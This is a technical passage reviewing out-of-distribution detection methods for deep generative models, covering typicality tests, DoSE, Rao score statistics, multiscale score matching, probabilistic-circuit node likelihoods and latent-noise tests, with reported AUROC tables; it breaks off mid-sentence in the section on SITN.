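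The annulus method comes from Choi, Jang and Alemi, who also proposed WAIC. It measures typicality in the latent space of a flow, where the distribution should be Gaussian, so the entropy is known exactly and the typical set is a thin shell of radius √d. It flags an input if its latent noise z lies far from that shell. Nalisnick and colleagues tested a modified version, which detected 96% of NotMNIST pairs under Glow, compared with 8% for the typicality test, but missed every batch of MNIST digits.

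They suggest that the typicality test benefits from using the log-determinant, which the annulus method ignores. This fits the earlier finding that images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images mainly in the log-determinant.

### What an average likelihood cannot detect

A test is consistent if its chance of detecting a difference approaches 1 as the batch grows. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that theirs is consistent unless the typical set of the OOD distribution q lies inside that of the model p. The limit of the statistic makes this condition easier to interpret. As M grows, ε̂ approaches

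| H(q) + KL(q ‖ p) − H(p) |,

provided that Ĥ is accurate. This is zero when q has less entropy than p by exactly KL(q ‖ p). The two distributions may otherwise be completely different. Containment of one typical set in another sounds like a rare coincidence, but all it takes is for a single average to match. If the averages nearly match, detection is possible in principle but requires very large batches.

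A model with high entropy has a large typical set, which leaves more room for out-of-distribution inputs to fall inside it. This may explain why the results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet depend so much on which dataset the model was trained on. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 flags every batch of ten ImageNet images, while Glow trained on the more varied ImageNet flags only 20% of CIFAR-10 batches of that size.

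The typicality test fails most clearly when in-distribution and OOD data have matching likelihoods. The PixelCNN gave NotMNIST letters almost the same distribution of likelihoods as images of clothing, so larger batches did not help. The model still contained useful information, because a test that compares the gradients of the log-likelihood at each image flagged all NotMNIST batches at M = 10. With Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all peaked at nearly the same value. The average for the OOD data was even closer to Ĥ than the average for new faces, so any threshold that caught the OOD data would also have flagged the faces. PixelCNN and the VAE showed less overlap on these datasets, so the failure depends on the model as well as the data.

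For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at M = 150. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by calling CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100. However, CIFAR-100 is a separate collection with its own classes, and their condition concerns the reverse case, where the OOD typical set lies inside the model's. A simpler explanation is that the two datasets have nearly the same average likelihood, which fits the AUROCs close to 0.5 that Serrà and colleagues found for the plain likelihood on this pair.

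Single inputs can also match the average while looking nothing like a typical draw. Under the standard Gaussian, the score depends only on the distance from the mode:

|−log p(x) − H| = ½ | ‖x‖² − d |.

A vector of 3,072 ones has a squared norm of 3,072, so its score is zero. Genuine draws score about 31 nats on average, so by this measure the vector is more typical than almost any of them. *The Typical Set of a High-Dimensional Gaussian Distribution* describes typical draws more broadly as those that match the aggregate statistics expected under the distribution, and the norm is only one of these. Unlike the vector of ones, a genuine draw also has values that average near zero and follow a bell curve.

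*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), by Wang, Dai and colleagues, gives a subtler example. They pick a random point on a circle of radius √2 and repeat its two coordinates until the vector is full. Every such vector has the norm of a typical draw from a standard Gaussian, so it passes the typicality test, but a test for correlation between values two places apart easily detects the repetition.

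Opposite kinds of damage can cancel in the same way. In the Gaussian signal used earlier, setting half of the 3,072 coefficients to zero raises the expected log-density by 768 nats, and adding noise that doubles the variance of the other half lowers it by 768. Together they leave the expected log-density unchanged, even though half the signal is missing and the rest is badly corrupted. Typicality would have an AUROC of only about 0.61, entirely because the log-densities are more spread out. JPEG compression may be a practical example, because it removes fine texture but adds edges between blocks. On JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 images, Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.45 for the likelihood and 0.44 for typicality.

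### How widely the likelihoods of real images vary

The Gaussian shell is thin because the log-density of each draw is close to the average. Whether the same is true of photographs has to be tested. The only proofs of this concentration that Wang and colleagues know of are for log-concave distributions, such as the Gaussian, and for stationary ergodic processes, which are sequences whose statistics stay the same throughout. Many practical applications involve distributions of neither kind.

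Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) measured the spread directly in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. They trained a network to output −log p for an image at any level of added noise. One training objective, the denoising task used in diffusion models, teaches the network how the density changes as the image changes. On its own, this can leave the relative density of well-separated groups of images undetermined, so a second objective teaches the network how the density changes with the noise level. At high noise the groups merge into a nearly Gaussian distribution, whose density is known, and this fixes the values for clean images.

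The log-densities of 50,000 greyscale 64 × 64-pixel test images from ImageNet spanned 34.4 decibels per dimension. A difference of 10 decibels per dimension multiplies the density by 10 for every pixel, so the highest and lowest densities differ by a factor of about 10^14,000. The images with the highest density show small objects on blank backgrounds, and those with the lowest are full of texture. Both kinds appear in the dataset, so the low-density images must occupy a volume larger by a similar factor. Photographs therefore do not lie in a single thin shell of nearly constant density.

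A Gumbel distribution fits the values well. This is a skewed bell curve, here with its long tail towards high probability. Its scale of 3.17 decibels per dimension implies a standard deviation of about 3,800 nats per image, compared with 45 for a Gaussian with the same number of dimensions. Histograms for CelebA and CIFAR-10 are skewed in the same direction, but the Gumbel curve fits them less closely.

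There is good evidence that the spread does not come from random error in the network. Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images, and the two gave nearly identical log-densities for each image. A bias common to both networks could still explain the spread. Guth and colleagues also warn that OOD detection with such a model may be unreliable, because training does not constrain the density away from the data. This warning matters less for the spread, which they measured on ordinary test images.

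The model also treats pixel values as continuous, which could be a problem because, with dequantisation, no 8-bit image could have a density above 256 per dimension, or 24.1 decibels. But the fitted curve puts only about 1% of images above that limit, so applying the limit would hardly narrow the distribution.

Guth and colleagues observe that a Gumbel distribution arises when a high-dimensional signal has no preferred direction and its distance from the centre follows an exponential distribution. This closely resembles the earlier explanation of the brain recordings, in which each segment had its own amplitude c. In those terms, the fitted Gumbel curve corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.94 for log c, nearly four times the 0.25 that fitted the recordings. For images, c represents both contrast and the overall amount of detail.

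### What a wide spread does to a single-input test

A two-sided threshold can still correct the worst reversals. Wang and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of CIFAR-10 and tested it against SVHN. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02, and its two-sided version had an AUROC of 0.76. Such a simple model shows the same reversal as a deep one, so they argue that the cause may be the geometry of high-dimensional distributions rather than a defect of deep networks. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead attribute the reversal to estimation error.

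But the threshold for a single input must be as wide as the spread of ID inputs. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, a false positive rate of 5% requires a threshold of 77 nats, or 0.036 bits per dimension. On the Gumbel curve for ImageNet, it requires 7.7 decibels, or about 2.6 bits per dimension. That is more than twice the gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 images under Glow. The comparison is rough because the datasets and models differ, but it shows why the test can miss an alteration that changes the likelihood considerably. Fog, for example, tends to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images. In the experiments of Bomatter and colleagues, its AUROC is 0.33 for likelihood but 0.48 for typicality.

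The skew also determines which genuine images the test wrongly flags. At the 5% threshold on the fitted curve, about 97% of false alarms would be images with unusually high likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues found such errors when they scored CIFAR-10 test images together with house numbers. The inputs with the highest typicality scores were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, which are rare but belong to the training distribution. They score highly because they are simple, so the typicality score still has a complexity bias, which now affects both ends of the scale.

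Typicality can even do worse than chance when the OOD likelihoods are less spread out than the ID likelihoods. This happened to Bomatter and colleagues with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA, where the AUROC was 0.421. The plain likelihood scored 0.496, so the two datasets have nearly the same centre. If both distributions are normal with the same mean, the AUROC of typicality is

(2/π) arctan(σ_OOD / σ_ID),

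and a value of 0.421 requires the likelihoods of faces to be about 78% as widely spread as those of CIFAR-10 images. The faces then lie closer to the estimated entropy than the model's own kind of data.

Data made up of distinct groups are harder still. Guth and colleagues checked their training method on an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, both centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Typical draws from the two components differ in log-density by 1,000 × log 4, or 1,386 nats. The mixture's entropy is halfway between the two components' typical negative log-densities, about 693 nats from each. Log-densities within each component vary by only about 22 nats, so no draw from the mixture has a negative log-density near the entropy.

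However, a point about 49 units from the centre has a negative log-density equal to the entropy, so its typicality score is zero. Genuine draws lie at distances of about 32 or 126, so the mixture essentially never produces such a point. On single inputs, the score would rank these points as more normal than every genuine draw, giving an AUROC of 0. Larger batches would not help, because the average negative log-density of a batch of such points also equals the entropy exactly.

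## The case for DoSE and other multi-statistic scores

The mixture of two Gaussians shows that the typicality score can fail even when the log-likelihood contains enough information for detection. A histogram of the training data's log-likelihoods would have two peaks, and an input in the gap between them would stand out. Morningstar and colleagues propose density of states estimation (DoSE), which scores an input using a smoothed version of such a histogram instead of its distance from the average. DoSE also uses several of the model's statistics together, so an input that matches the training data on one can still stand out on another.

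### Rare values instead of low densities

In statistical physics, the density of states counts how many configurations of a system have a given energy. The lowest-energy configuration may be the most probable one, but the system will rarely have that energy if few configurations share it. Morningstar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to any statistic T(x) of a generative model. They treat an input as suspicious if few training inputs have a similar value of T, whether that value is high, low or in between.

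Whether a point looks abnormal depends on the statistic. The mode of a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian has every coordinate equal to zero. Its norm is clearly abnormal, since draws have norms near 10, and so is its largest coordinate, which is usually around 2.5 for a draw. But its first coordinate looks normal, because draws are more likely to have a first coordinate near zero than near any other value.

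The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a generative model, holding back some ID inputs for validation.
2. Compute the chosen statistics for every training input.
3. Fit a density estimator to their values.
4. Score the training and validation inputs with it.
5. Check that the two sets of scores agree.
6. Decide how many validation inputs to discard, and set the threshold accordingly.

For Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and its two terms, log p(z) and the log-determinant. A flow-matching model offers the same three, with the divergence integral in place of the log-determinant. For a VAE, Morningstar and colleagues use five:

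- the cross-entropy between the encoder's proposal q(z | x) and the prior
- the entropy of the proposal
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the prior
- the expected log-likelihood of the input given the proposed codes
- an estimate of log p(x) from 16 sampled codes.

These lists contain some redundancy. Any two of the flow's statistics determine the third, and the VAE's divergence is its cross-entropy minus its entropy.

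There are two ways to combine the statistics. The simpler one fits a separate kernel density estimate to each, which places a narrow bell curve φ of width h at the value of every training input and averages the curves:

f̂ⱼ(t) = (1/nh) Σᵢ φ((t − Tⱼ(xᵢ)) / h).

The score is the sum of log f̂ⱼ(Tⱼ(x)) over the statistics, and a low sum marks an input as OOD. Adding the logarithms treats the statistics as independent. The alternative is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around most of the training data in the joint space of all the statistics. Because the statistics vary on very different scales, Morningstar and colleagues first whiten them, rotating and rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

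Kernel densities fall off steeply outside the range of the training data. If h is a tenth of a statistic's standard deviation, a value one standard deviation beyond the most extreme training value lowers the log density by at least 50 nats. One badly abnormal statistic can therefore outweigh any number of normal ones.

### Two statistics that add up to the likelihood

A small example shows how adding the terms of the likelihood together loses information. Suppose a and b are the two terms of a flow's log-likelihood, shifted and scaled so that they are independent standard normal variables on ID data. Their sum is the log-likelihood, apart from a constant.

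An input with a = 3 and b = −3 has a sum of zero, exactly the ID average, so neither the likelihood nor the typicality score can identify it as unusual. With separate densities for a and b, however, its log-density is ½(3² + 3²) = 9 nats below the peak. Clean inputs are 1 nat below the peak on average, and only about one in 8,100 is 9 or more nats below.

Now suppose that a and b have a correlation of −0.9, so a high value of one usually comes with a low value of the other. At the point (1.5, 1.5), each statistic looks ordinary on its own, and the separate densities put the point only 2.25 nats below the peak. About one clean input in eight is at least as far below. But the variance of the sum is now 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, and its standard deviation is 0.45, so a sum of 3 lies 6.7 standard deviations from the average. Including the log-likelihood as a third statistic lowers the score by a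 further 22.5 nats. The third statistic therefore improves the kernel version even though the other two determine it, while the SVM can learn the correlation directly.

Morningstar and colleagues found the first of these patterns in a Glow trained on faces. When they plotted log p(z) against the log-determinant, CIFAR-10 images lay to one side of the faces, but the two terms added up to roughly the same likelihood for both datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues had seen the same overlap in likelihood and called it a fundamental limitation of deep generative models. The plot suggests that at least part of the problem lies in the test, since the two terms separate the datasets well and adding them together loses that separation.

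### What the bias–variance bound justifies

The theoretical support for DoSE is a bound on how often ID inputs fall outside a typical set. Let p be the true ID distribution and q any density. Call a set of s inputs typical if its average of −log q lies within ε of the entropy H(p). Then

P(not typical) ≤ [ KL(p ‖ q)² + Var(log q)/s ] / ε².

The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which the probability that a random quantity is at least ε from zero is no more than its mean square divided by ε². The mean square is the squared mean plus the variance, and here the mean is the divergence of q from p.

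Maximum-likelihood training reduces the divergence but not the variance. The variance is divided by the batch size s, so it hardly matters for large batches but can dominate for single inputs. Even a perfect model of the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian has a variance of 1,536. The bound is also loose. At a tolerance of 77 nats, it allows up to 26% of ID inputs to fall outside the typical set, although the actual share is 5%.

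The bound is therefore a reason to want a q whose log-density varies little over ID data. However, it involves no OOD distribution, so it gives no reason to expect that such a q will detect OOD inputs. A low false-alarm rate is not enough, since a detector that accepts every input has no false alarms. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, call the typical set an arbitrary choice for OOD detection, and Le Lan and Dinh say much the same about the region that Bishop's rule accepts.

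The theorem concerns a density over inputs, but DoSE fits a density over statistics, and that density need not integrate to 1 over the input space. The inequality still holds, because its proof uses only a mean and a variance, but its first term is no longer a true divergence. The bound also did not help in choosing statistics. When Morningstar and colleagues estimated it for each candidate, several had indistinguishable values. They could not tell which statistic was the most informative, so they used several together.

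### The 2020 results

Morningstar and colleagues published DoSE at AISTATS in 2021. The AUROCs below are from their 2020 preprint. They are for Glow models, except in the FashionMNIST row, which uses a VAE.

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE, kernel densities | DoSE, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
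| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, upside down | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.523 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

DoSE corrects the reversal on SVHN without the heavy losses that complexity corrections cause on other dataset pairs. A model trained on SVHN loses only 0.002 against CIFAR-10 with kernel densities. The SVM does clearly better than the separate densities on faces against CIFAR-10, as expected if the relation between the statistics helps with detection.

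The rows with faces need some caution, because studies report very different results for the plain likelihood on face images. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, Morningstar and colleagues report 0.914, Kirichenko and colleagues 0.560, and Bomatter and colleagues 0.496. The results may differ because each team cropped and shrank the faces differently. If so, some of DoSE's success on these rows may come from traces of the resizing.

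With three statistics from Glow, DoSE still barely detects CIFAR-100 or upside-down photographs. Turning a photograph upside down is a useful test because it changes the arrangement but not the colours, and barely changes the complexity. The AUROC is 0.510 for upside-down house numbers and 0.507 for mirrored CIFAR-10 photographs, though the second result is hardly a failure, since a car facing left is as normal as one facing right. Flipped faces were an exception, with AUROCs above 0.9 even for mirror images. A mirrored face still looks ordinary, so the model may have picked up an asymmetry in the lighting or processing of the photographs. With a VAE trained on handwritten digits, DoSE did worse than the plain likelihood on flipped images, with an AUROC of 0.760 against 0.839 for mirrored digits.

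Judging from the images each method flags, Morningstar and colleagues think DoSE tends to flag images with strong colour contrast as OOD, while typicality wrongly flags CIFAR-10 images with very plain or very noisy backgrounds. They call this reading speculative, but it suggests that DoSE, too, responds largely to low-level appearance.

Both versions of DoSE have an average rank across all dataset pairs of 1.2 among the methods compared. The plain likelihood averages 2.2, ahead of typicality at 2.7, because the average gives easy pairs, including random noise, the same weight as difficult ones.

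Ren's likelihood ratio comes last at 4.19, but this comparison is a poor test of it. Its AUROCs match the plain likelihood's to three decimals on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, CelebA and SVHN, and differ by 0.001 against ImageNet, so subtracting the background model's log-likelihood barely changed the ranking of images. Morningstar and colleagues used a single mutation rate of 0.15 and suspect that the ratio needs a different type of model. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Kim and Yoon later obtained 0.848 for the ratio with Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. WAIC's AUROC on the same pair, 0.143, is close to the 0.146 that Ren and colleagues found.

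### Memorisation and useless statistics

DoSE compares new inputs with the training data, so it works only if the model's statistics are similar for training images and new ID images. A model that has memorised its training set assigns those images unusually high likelihoods, and DoSE then flags new ID images as rare. Morningstar and colleagues found that both Glow and the VAE memorised heavily unless the researchers intervened.

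For Glow, they added a penalty on large weights. For the VAE, they trained only the decoder during the first epoch, using codes drawn from the prior. They then gave the divergence term in the VAE's objective a weight of 100 and halved that weight every three epochs, which kept the encoder's proposals close to the prior early in training. With these changes, the mismatch between the scores of training images and those of a held-out 10% dropped to around 1% for most models.

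According to the abstract, DoSE "can be trivially applied to any existing, trained model", but a model trained without these measures may fail the check. Fitting the densities to held-out images instead should remove the mismatch, though there would be fewer images to fit them to.

Users have no OOD data for choosing statistics, so they may include every statistic the model can compute. Morningstar and colleagues tested how much this could hurt detection on FashionMNIST against MNIST by adding useless statistics, drawn from the same normal distribution for both datasets. Adding 10,000 of these lowered the AUROC by about 0.01, and adding 300,000 lowered it by 0.04. They also tested a worst case, in which each new statistic gives every OOD input the most common value possible. About 20 of these noticeably harmed the SVM version of DoSE, and about 100 harmed the kernel version. DoSE fell below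 competing methods after roughly 300 were added.

Morningstar and colleagues conclude that there may be no strong need to choose statistics carefully, which is probably too optimistic for subtle shifts. Each useless statistic adds noise with variance ½ to the score, so 10,000 of them add a standard deviation of about 71 nats. The AUROC can stay high despite this noise only if most digits already stood out by hundreds of nats. The point (3, −3) from the earlier example stands out by 8 nats relative to the average clean input. Just 100 useless statistics would lower the AUROC for such points from 0.9999 to about 0.79.

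### Combining significance tests

Kernel density estimates require a choice of kernel width, and they ignore prior knowledge of whether high or low values of a statistic are suspicious. In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) therefore use only statistics for which high values, but not low ones, suggest that an input is OOD. They cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that no single statistic is best for detecting every kind of OOD data, and they combine two that can be computed for any differentiable generative model.

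One is the typicality score. The other is Rao's score statistic, a classical test from 1948 based on the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's weights θ:

S(x) = ∇ log p(x)ᵀ I(θ)⁻¹ ∇ log p(x).

The gradient describes how to change the weights to make x more likely, and the Fisher information matrix I(θ) describes how much such gradients normally vary. The full matrix is too large to invert for a deep network, so Bergamin and colleagues keep only its diagonal, which they estimate from the training data. In effect, they divide the squared gradient for each weight by its average over training images and add up the results. An input scores highly if its gradients for many weights are much larger than those of training images.

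Other classical tests, including the likelihood-ratio test that underlies likelihood regret, require refitting the model to each new input. Bergamin and colleagues tried to approximate two of these tests with a few optimisation steps, but the updates were too unstable to use.

To combine the two statistics, they convert each into a p-value, the share of held-out ID images with a higher value. Fisher's method then computes

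X² = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂),

which follows a known chi-squared distribution on ID data if the tests are independent. Two p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.017, so two weak warnings make a stronger one. On the other hand, a p-value of 0.001 combined with an uninformative 0.5 becomes 0.004, which weakens a clear warning from a single test.

Bergamin and colleagues illustrate the choice with a standard Gaussian whose only learned parameter is its mean. The score statistic for a batch is then the squared norm of the sum of its inputs. Two OOD inputs drawn from the same Gaussian but restricted to positive coordinates have typical norms, so a typicality test doesn't flag them. But because their coordinates all have the same sign, the score statistic in 3,072 dimensions lies about 25 standard deviations above its ID average. An input at the mode has a score statistic of zero, the least suspicious value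 possible, but a typicality test flags it easily.

But this advantage over typicality disappears for single inputs. With a batch of one, the score statistic is the squared norm, so a single input with positive coordinates passes both tests. In a deep network, the gradient covers millions of weights and can contain more information, so we have to measure whether the two tests complement each other. The table gives their AUROCs for single images. The gradient norm leaves out the Fisher information. The last column uses kernel densities to combine typicality and the score statistic, as DoSE does.

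| Trained on | OOD images | Model | Gradient norm | Typicality | Score statistic | Fisher's method | Kernel densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | PixelCNN++ | 0.871 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.882 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Glow | 0.890 | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.792 | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow | 0.859 | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
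| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Hierarchical VAE | 0.807 | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 | 0.818 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Glow | 0.555 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.584 |

Fisher's method usually beats the kernel densities, but only modestly, and the choice of statistics seems to matter more. For Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, typicality alone scores 0.865 in Bergamin's experiments and 0.870 in Morningstar's, so the two sets of models are probably comparable. Adding the score statistic to typicality raises Bergamin's AUROC to 0.868 at best, while adding log p(z) and the log-determinant to the likelihood raised Morningstar's to 0.973. However, Bergamin's statistics also work for models without those two terms.

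Results also depend on training details that barely change the likelihood. A second Glow, trained on FashionMNIST with a different optimiser, had a likelihood within 0.02 bits per dimension of the one in the table, but its typicality score had an AUROC of 0.699 against MNIST instead of 0.481. The plain gradient norm does well in the table but fails with models trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. Dividing by the Fisher information is therefore safer, although it is somewhat less accurate on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Bergamin and colleagues suspect that the diagonal approximation gets worse as models grow.

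Their p-values are also useful when OOD inputs are rare and false alarms could outnumber detections. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses them to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. It sorts the p-values of m inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. With α = 0.1, at most about one in ten flagged inputs should be a false alarm. The procedure kept false alarms within the limit on FashionMNIST, but with models trained on CIFAR-10, where the tests are weaker, it did so only for larger values of α.

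### Gradients at several noise levels

The gradient of the log-density can also be taken with respect to the input x instead of the weights. Diffusion models learn this gradient, confusingly also called the score, at many levels of added noise. In *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) measure its length at L noise levels, which gives a vector of L numbers for each image. They then fit an auxiliary model to the training images' vectors, as DoSE does with its statistics, and flag images whose vectors fall outside the region the training vectors occupy. The auxiliary model can be a mixture of Gaussians, a small flow or a k-NN search.

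A single noise level is not enough, because an outlier may lie on a small peak of its own, where the density is low but flat. Mahmood and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional distribution that has its inliers around 10, a region of low density around 30 and a small isolated peak around 50. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is enough to reveal points near 30 by their steep gradients. Points on the small peak stand out only at a standard deviation of 20, when the blurred density of the inliers reaches them. But that much noise makes some outliers closer to the inliers hard to distinguish from inliers. A similar problem occurred with real images. At the lowest noise level, a network trained on clothing gave digits about the same gradient lengths as clothing, but the two were much better separated in a plot of all ten levels.

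The Gaussian signal from earlier sections suggests what these numbers measure. If noise of variance σ² is added to the training distribution, the squared length of the gradient at x is

Σᵢ xᵢ² / (sᵢ² + σ²)².

With little noise, weak coefficients dominate the sum, because dividing by the square of a small variance magnifies them. With a lot of noise, all coefficients get nearly the same weight, so the strong ones dominate. The L numbers therefore act like a rough spectrum of the input.

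This matters when an input is damaged in ways whose effects on the likelihood cancel out. Suppose that half of the 3,072 coefficients have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.0001. Setting the low-variance coefficients to zero and doubling the variance of the others leaves the expected log-density unchanged. But the squared gradient length falls by a factor of about 5,000 when there is almost no noise, and doubles at σ = 1. A density fitted to the squared gradient lengths at both noise levels would easily flag the input.

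With SVHN as the ID data, all three auxiliary models reached an AUROC of 1.000 against photographs from TinyImageNet and LSUN. The plain likelihood is nearly perfect in that direction too, so we learn little about the reversal from this result. Mahmood and colleagues also report that their method separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN effectively, but their main comparison is with two classifier scores, not with other generative methods. They also mention that Grathwohl and colleagues studied models with a computable likelihood and found neither the gradients nor the likelihood reliable for OOD detection, though that work did not use several noise levels.

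Later versions keep the same design. *Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching* (2023) changes the type of noise, and *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) trains on a continuous range of noise levels so users can choose which levels to inspect at test time.

### Node likelihoods in probabilistic circuits

Some generative models contain many smaller distributions whose likelihoods can serve as statistics. A probabilistic circuit, for example, starts from simple distributions over single variables. Its product nodes multiply distributions over different variables, and its sum nodes mix distributions over the same variables. So every node represents a distribution over part of the input, except the root, which represents a distribution over all of it.

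Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe an input by the likelihoods at a selected set of nodes. Their test is for batches. It averages these vectors over T inputs and measures the Euclidean distance from the average expected under the circuit. For suitably structured circuits, both the expected vector and its covariance matrix Σ can be computed exactly, which gives the approximate threshold

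τ = √( tr Σ / T + (z/T) √(2 tr Σ²) ),

where z is 1.645 for a nominal false positive rate of 5%. Unlike DoSE and the typicality test, this method needs no held-out data. It is limited to discrete variables, because the threshold relies on every node likelihood lying between 0 and 1.

The table gives average results on five tabular datasets, where one class of each is ID and the others are OOD. False alarms are batches of real, held-out ID data that the test flagged as OOD.

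| Batch size | Node likelihoods, OOD detected | Node likelihoods, false alarms | Typicality, OOD detected | Typicality, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 72% | 7% | 35% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% | 61% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 18% | 85% | 75% |

With batches of ten or more inputs, the node likelihoods detect far more OOD data than typicality does. On single inputs, they flag OOD data no more often than ID data, probably because the distance is unscaled. The probability of a whole row is tiny compared with that of a single value, so nodes covering only a few variables should dominate the distance. A single row can contain common values in an uncommon combination, whereas over a batch, even small changes in how often each value occurs add up. Membership Circuits, a test for single inputs by other researchers, combines p-values from the nodes on the way up to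 the root.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Bhumika K and colleagues estimated the baselines' reference values from only as many samples as the test batch contained, although they could have drawn many more from the circuit. The absolute figures also need some care, because the best combination in a separate comparison of node types, input and sum nodes, detected 37% of batches of ten, while the main results give 72% for what appears to be the same combination.

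Adding product nodes to that combination lowered detection at every batch size, from 92% to 81% at T = 100. Including every available statistic can therefore lower detection, in contrast to the robustness that Morningstar and colleagues found. Keeping the nodes separate also helps identify which variables have changed, because the nodes with the largest discrepancies point to them. When a batch of eights replaced zeros, the flagged nodes clustered in the centre of the image, where only an eight has a stroke.

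False alarms increase with batch size because the circuit does not fit the data exactly. The threshold is correct for data drawn from the circuit, but real ID data differ slightly, and a large enough batch makes the difference detectable. At T = 1,000, the false-alarm rate was 18% on handwritten digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. It was 82% at the full 28 × 28 pixels, where the circuit fits less well and small errors accumulate over many more nodes.

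## The case for testing the latent noise instead

DoSE treats the two terms of a flow's log-likelihood as separate statistics. Bomatter and colleagues drop the likelihood and test the latent noise instead, because in their view every score built on the likelihood, including typicality and DoSE, inherits its complexity bias. A flow that has perfectly learned the ID distribution maps ID inputs to independent standard Gaussian values. A 32 × 32 colour image gives 3,072 of these values, which is enough for a statistical test on a single input.

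### What an invertible map preserves

The argument rests on a property of invertible maps. Let p be the ID distribution, q an OOD distribution, and f(p) and f(q) the distributions of their latent noise. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(f(q) ‖ f(p)),

and f(p) is standard Gaussian noise if the flow is perfect. OOD inputs therefore differ from Gaussian noise by exactly as much as they differ from ID data. Stretching, which can give a smooth image a high density, has no effect on this quantity because it changes p and q by the same factor.

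The equality concerns whole distributions, so the most direct way to use it is to test a group of inputs. Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022), in *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, map every input in a group to its latent noise and project the results onto 50 random directions. For ID inputs, the projections onto any direction should follow a standard normal distribution. The group's score is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from that distribution, averaged over the directions. This distance is the largest gap, across all thresholds, between the observed and expected shares of values below the threshold. Random directions can reveal dependence between coordinates that doesn't show up along the original axes. For example, two Gaussian coordinates with a correlation of 0.8 can each be standard normal, but their projection onto the diagonal direction (1, −1)/√2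 has a variance of 0.2 instead of 1.

Real flows are imperfect, so a second version of the test compares the projections with those of training inputs instead of with an ideal Gaussian. With a RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, this version had an AUROC of 0.83 for groups of five house-number images (SVHN) and 0.98 for groups of ten, compared with 0.89 and 0.95 for the typicality test. For faces, it had 0.77 and 0.90, compared with 0.67 and 0.81. The typicality test did better when SVHN was the in-distribution data, but its AUROC fell to 0.42 for groups of five faces under a CIFAR-100 model. The latent test stayed above 0.5 on all 17 pairs of datasets.

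Random projections cannot test a single input, though. The projections of one vector onto many random directions follow a normal curve whose width depends only on the vector's length. The vector of ones, which the typicality score fails to flag, would therefore pass this test too.

### The two statistics of SITN

Bomatter and colleagues' Signal in the Noise (SITN) score treats the D values of one latent vector as D separate draws from a standard Gaussian. Such draws are normally distributed and independent, and SITN uses one statistic to test each property.

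The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the share of values below each point with the share expected for a standard Gaussian, and gives extra weight to the tails. With the values sorted from lowest to highest, and Φ again the standard normal distribution function, it is

S_AD = −D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))].

For Gaussian draws, the Anderson–Darling statistic averages about 1 and exceeds 2.5 about 5% of the time. A wrong mean, variance or shape raises it.

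The second statistic uses a Fourier transform, which splits the latent vector into wave patterns and gives the power of each. For independent Gaussian values, the powers follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The coefficient of variation,

S_CV = σ_PSD / μ_PSD,

divides the standard deviation of the powers by their mean, so it should be close to 1. If values at some fixed spacing are correlated, power collects at certain frequencies and the ratio rises. Unlike the standard Ljung–Box test, this statistic doesn't require the user to choose the largest spacing to examine.

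The vector of ones fails both tests. Because all its values are equal, the first formula reduces to

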